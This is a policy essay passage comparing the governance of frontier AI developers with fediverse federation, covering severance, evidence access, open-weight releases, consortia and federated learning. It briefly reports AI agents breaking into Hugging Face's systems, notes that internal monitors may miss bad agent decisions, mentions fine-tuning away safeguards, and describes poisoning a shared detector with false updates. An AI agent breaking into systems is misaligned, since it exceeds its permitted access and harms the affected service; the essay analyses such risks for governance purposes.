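Followers can also save money by watching the leaders. If a company had learned enough to skip all of OpenAI's experiments in 2024, it could have paid about $500 million instead of $5 billion. MiniMax, which spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, may have done something like this. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's, though, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to show whether followers save this way. Followers can do so only while another company pays for the experiments.

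### Cutting off a developer leaves the danger in place

Blocking a server keeps out its spam, and rejecting a certificate authority keeps out its forged certificates. But an AI accident could hurt everyone, even if other developers had cut off the one that caused it.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing such an accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. If four of them cut off the fifth, the fifth still has its chips, staff and models, so the chance of an accident stays at 4.9 per cent.

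Severance could even make things worse. If the fifth developer no longer hears about flaws that the others discover, its own risk might double to 2 per cent, which would bring the total to 5.9 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of an accident at the fifth developer would rise from 9.6 to 18.3 per cent.

The threat of severance can still be useful if it changes the developer's behaviour. Suppose the threat either persuades the developer to halve its risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or fails, in which case the others carry it out and the risk doubles to 2 per cent. If the threat works with probability p, the average risk is 0.5p + 2(1 − p) per cent, which is below 1 per cent only if p is more than two-thirds.

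The other developers can improve these odds by continuing to share safety information with a developer they have otherwise cut off. A failed threat then leaves the risk at 1 per cent, so the threat is worth making if it has any chance of success.

A developer can block some harm from AI by cutting the link it travels through, such as when a rival's agents flood a service with false requests. But a rule about whose agents to accept would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems, because they broke in.

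### Most of the evidence is indoors

An administrator who receives a complaint about another server can usually read that server's public posts, but outsiders cannot see how a frontier developer trains its models or uses them internally.

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, recently showed how much access to a company's internal information can matter. Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

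Anthropic also removed much of the evidence before METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Fediverse administrators don't face this problem, because evidence that a server sends spam doesn't help anyone build a more powerful server.

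Developers sometimes publish their own figures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 agents working at once on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many bad decisions the monitors missed.

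OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and proposed it as a common measure for limits on AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* praises the company for showing rivals its progress more clearly. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the same measure for Claude models.

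He also argued that the measure is unreliable, because developers can greatly improve a model afterwards with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. IT之家 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, in which a lower loss means better prediction and a higher score means greater ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
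| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An administrator who judges a server by its posts sees the harm directly, but AI developers still have to agree on what to measure. For example, a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

### A release is permanent

An administrator can lift a block, although users then have to rebuild the connections they lost. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can get around a model's safeguards by training it further.

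Suppose criminals use a model to do 1 unit of damage a month, and the developer notices after two months. If the developer then withdraws the model, the total damage is 2 units. If the weights are public and remain useful to criminals for two years, the total is 24 units.

Ending someone's licence to a model doesn't remove their copy of it. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence for open models, for example, ends the rights of anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the model, but they still have the file even though they may no longer have permission to run it.

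Tech Policy Press replies that dangerous weights might not be easy to obtain after a government outlawed them. Most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and an American ban could reach both. The point is fair for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but weaker for smaller ones, because new laptops can run models with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). A ban would also do little about computers in other countries.

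A federation therefore has to check an open model before its release, since penalties afterward would come too late. Britain's AI Security Institute considers it especially important to choose the training data carefully and to give auditors full access to the model before the developer decides whether to publish it.

Astral Codex Ten treats waiting as less dangerous. It argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly to the first serious incident, so AI-assisted hacking would probably lead to a ban long before it caused a collapse. It concedes that bioterrorism might not give the same warning, because attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. A ban after the first incident would also leave existing copies in circulation.

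Closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weights models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. So if every closed developer held back a dangerous capability, the public might get about half a year to prepare before an open model had it.

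### Five developers and a lead that may grow

Epoch AI identified only five labs at the frontier of computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and the AI business of SpaceX. Hardly anyone notices when one of the fediverse's 29,000 servers leaves, but an agreement among five developers would lose a fifth of its members if one left. There are also fewer independent opinions about who is at fault. The maintainer of a Mastodon blocklist can consult 27 others, while a developer accused of recklessness has only four peers to judge the claim, all of them competitors.

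An AI developer can use its best model to help build the next one, whereas a large server attracts more users but doesn't automatically become better at writing server software. Infobae reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026. In his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and notes the company's warning that it could lose to rivals without such AI.

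Suppose developer B is 6 months behind developer A. If A's model doubles the speed of A's research, while B's weaker model makes B only 50 per cent faster, A will do 24 months' work in the next year and B will do 18. The gap will grow from 6 months of work to 12. If both double their speed, the gap will stay at 6 months of work, and B will reach A's current position in only 3 months.

The leading developers show little sign yet of pulling away. Astral Codex Ten observes that open models have stayed about six months behind the leaders for several years. But this comparison covers only released models, so it could miss a growing lead inside one company. A company with such a lead would have less to fear from its rivals' penalties and less need of their help. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on common rules while they are still fairly close together.

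### What developers can still share cheaply

The comparison with digital goods works well for many things that surround a frontier model.

| What developers share | What copies easily | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Agent protocols | The specification | The time of the people who maintain it |
| Test suites | The questions and scoring software | New questions that no model has trained on |
| Threat reports | The description of an attack | Investigators, and readers who can keep a secret |
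| Patent licences | Permission to use an invention | Legal work |
| Open models | The weights | The means to train a successor |

Published test questions lose their value once models have trained on them, but testing methods stay useful. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices carry out simulated steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. Any developer can copy this design, but each has to recruit novices and pay for its own trial.

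Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to classify shared resources like these using a grid of 40 cells. The grid pairs five layers of AI (data, computing, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight design principles, such as clear membership or penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. Each cell shows how far an arrangement follows one principle in one layer.

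A dataset or test suite counts as a commons in this scheme even though copying doesn't use it up, because somebody has to document it, correct it and pay to host it. Large companies may benefit most from a free library or benchmark while contributing least to its upkeep.

Garrido-Merchán places ten recurring kinds of arrangement on the grid, including data cooperatives, public computing programmes and open-model projects. Data-sharing arrangements are the most developed. The biggest gaps are in energy and graduated penalties, since most groups can do little to a member that breaks the rules except expel it.

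The paper also argues that sharing only one layer is fragile. A company can publish a model's weights while keeping the data and chips private, so outsiders still depend on it for the next version. Computing is the hardest layer to share because a supplier can easily measure it and refuse to provide it. The United States and the European Union both have programmes that give researchers or companies access to public computers, but officials decide who gets the time.

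The paper's best example of sharing across layers is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. The collaboration published the weights in 2022, and researchers later measured the emissions from training. BLOOM shows that such a project is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that such a group can keep paying for successors. Garrido-Merchán's ratings of how well each arrangement works are judgements rather than measurements.

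### Splitting the bill for a model

Companies that rely on open models could pay for them together. Nathan Lambert calls this inevitable in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects that as training grows more expensive, fewer companies will give away models near the frontier, while more companies will come to depend on them. A $2 billion model would cost ten members $200 million each, or fifty members $40 million each.

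A company that paid nothing could still download the finished weights. Lambert suggests giving members some influence over the design, such as the model's size, and early access so they can prepare their own products. These benefits alone would need to be worth the fee.

The closest thing to a consortium so far is Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which Lambert describes as an attempt to start one with a single company's money. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* cites reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on open models. Nvidia gains when anyone trains or runs a model, because it sells the chips. But Lambert can imagine Nvidia withdrawing if its models competed too well with its largest customers, if its chip profits fell, or if the models became valuable enough to keep to itself.

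Lambert admits that he instinctively expects a consortium to fail, because training a good model requires a single focused team. One of his readers at Interconnects argues that companies contributing to the Linux operating system share its core and compete on the products they build around it. AI developers, the reader says, compete on the model itself, so each would want the shared model to stay slightly worse than its own. A consortium of frontier developers would probably have this problem, but one made up of banks, hospitals and software companies might avoid it, since they would use the model rather than sell it.

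### Training one model in many places

Consortium members could also train a model together while keeping their own data and computers. *Social Learning* (2023) describes the usual method, federated learning. A central server sends every participant the current weights. Each participant uses its own data to calculate adjustments to the weights and sends back only those adjustments. The server combines them into a new version and repeats the process.

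Suppose two hospitals together train a model to read scans, but neither shows the other its patients' scans. The first calculates from 1,000 scans that a certain weight should rise by 0.3. The second, with 3,000 scans, calculates a rise of 0.1. If the server gives each scan equal importance, it raises the weight by (1,000 × 0.3 + 3,000 × 0.1) ÷ 4,000, or 0.15.

This becomes difficult with large models. A full set of adjustments for BLOOM's 176 billion parameters would be about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it once over a connection of one gigabit a second would take 47 minutes, and training requires many thousands of steps. In 2023, *Social Learning* judged this too demanding for the largest models and proposed that models teach each other by exchanging written instructions and examples instead.

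Engineers have since reduced the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others. With one exchange every 100 steps, the sites send 99 per cent less data. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, after training it this way on computers across three continents. INTELLECT-1 showed that the method could work between distant owners, though on a model far smaller than BLOOM. The method doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so a group would still need as much computing as a frontier developer uses.

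Frontier developers might find federated learning more useful for a smaller job. They could use it to train a shared program to spot the fraudulent accounts that rivals use to copy their models, without showing one another their customers' conversations. But they would have to trust each other's contributions. A member could send false adjustments to make the program ignore that member's own fraudulent accounts, and Garrido-Merchán notes that exclusion is usually the only penalty such groups have.

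### Who controls the result?

Communities on Mastodon control their own servers, but in federated learning the finished model usually belongs to whoever organised the training. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Users' phones help improve its model while their typing stays on the phone, but Google controls the model.

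Perry and colleagues looked for better arrangements among artists. In the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative, each studio keeps its own archive and members vote every quarter on how to run the trust. Members can withdraw a work from the archive, but they can't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it. In another project, 15 British choirs recorded a dataset and agreed to its use for training AI. The choirs still don't decide who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to the models after the exhibition they sang for.

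If five developers trained a fraud detector together and one left, that developer could take a copy of the weights, and the others could keep theirs. Nobody could easily remove what the model had learned from the departing member's data. Besides consenting to training, the members would therefore need to decide beforehand who may hold the weights, who may change them, and whether a former member receives later versions.

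### Arguments for a more federated AI

Some writers want federation to limit the power of AI companies over everyone else. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, proposes that libraries, unions and other local institutions run their own AI systems, connected by open protocols. A county historical society might run one that answers questions from its archive and cites the box and folder for each answer. The system would shut down unless the society's board renewed it every three years. People could move their history with an AI assistant to another provider, as they can move a phone number.

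Stanger's plan would limit openness by requiring people to prove their identity before using the most dangerous capabilities. She also answers the objection that sharing is too risky for the United States while it races China. She argues that a democracy will never beat an authoritarian state at centralising power, and does better by having many independent institutions.

She estimates that starting with 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that a full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five, or up to $15 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on computing at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. The libraries could therefore run and adapt models but could hardly train frontier models of their own. They would depend on companies to publish weights, which those companies could stop doing.

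Stanger says her ideas already work in Taiwan. Her main example is a panel of 447 citizens who discussed how online platforms should deal with scams. The government then changed the law. This is good evidence that the public can help write rules for technology, but it doesn't show that local institutions can run AI systems well.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, cites the history of the internet, which grew from a research network with open protocols, though its openness was never inevitable. He is right that an open system can spread despite powerful incumbents. But a protocol is cheap to copy and improve, while he himself puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Universities whose research made these models possible can no longer afford to build them.

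Local control could still give people an alternative if they disliked how a company treated them, and a library could switch to another open model if its supplier changed the terms. But local control would protect people much less from accidents. A town that ran all its own AI systems would be as exposed as any other town to a mistake at a frontier developer.
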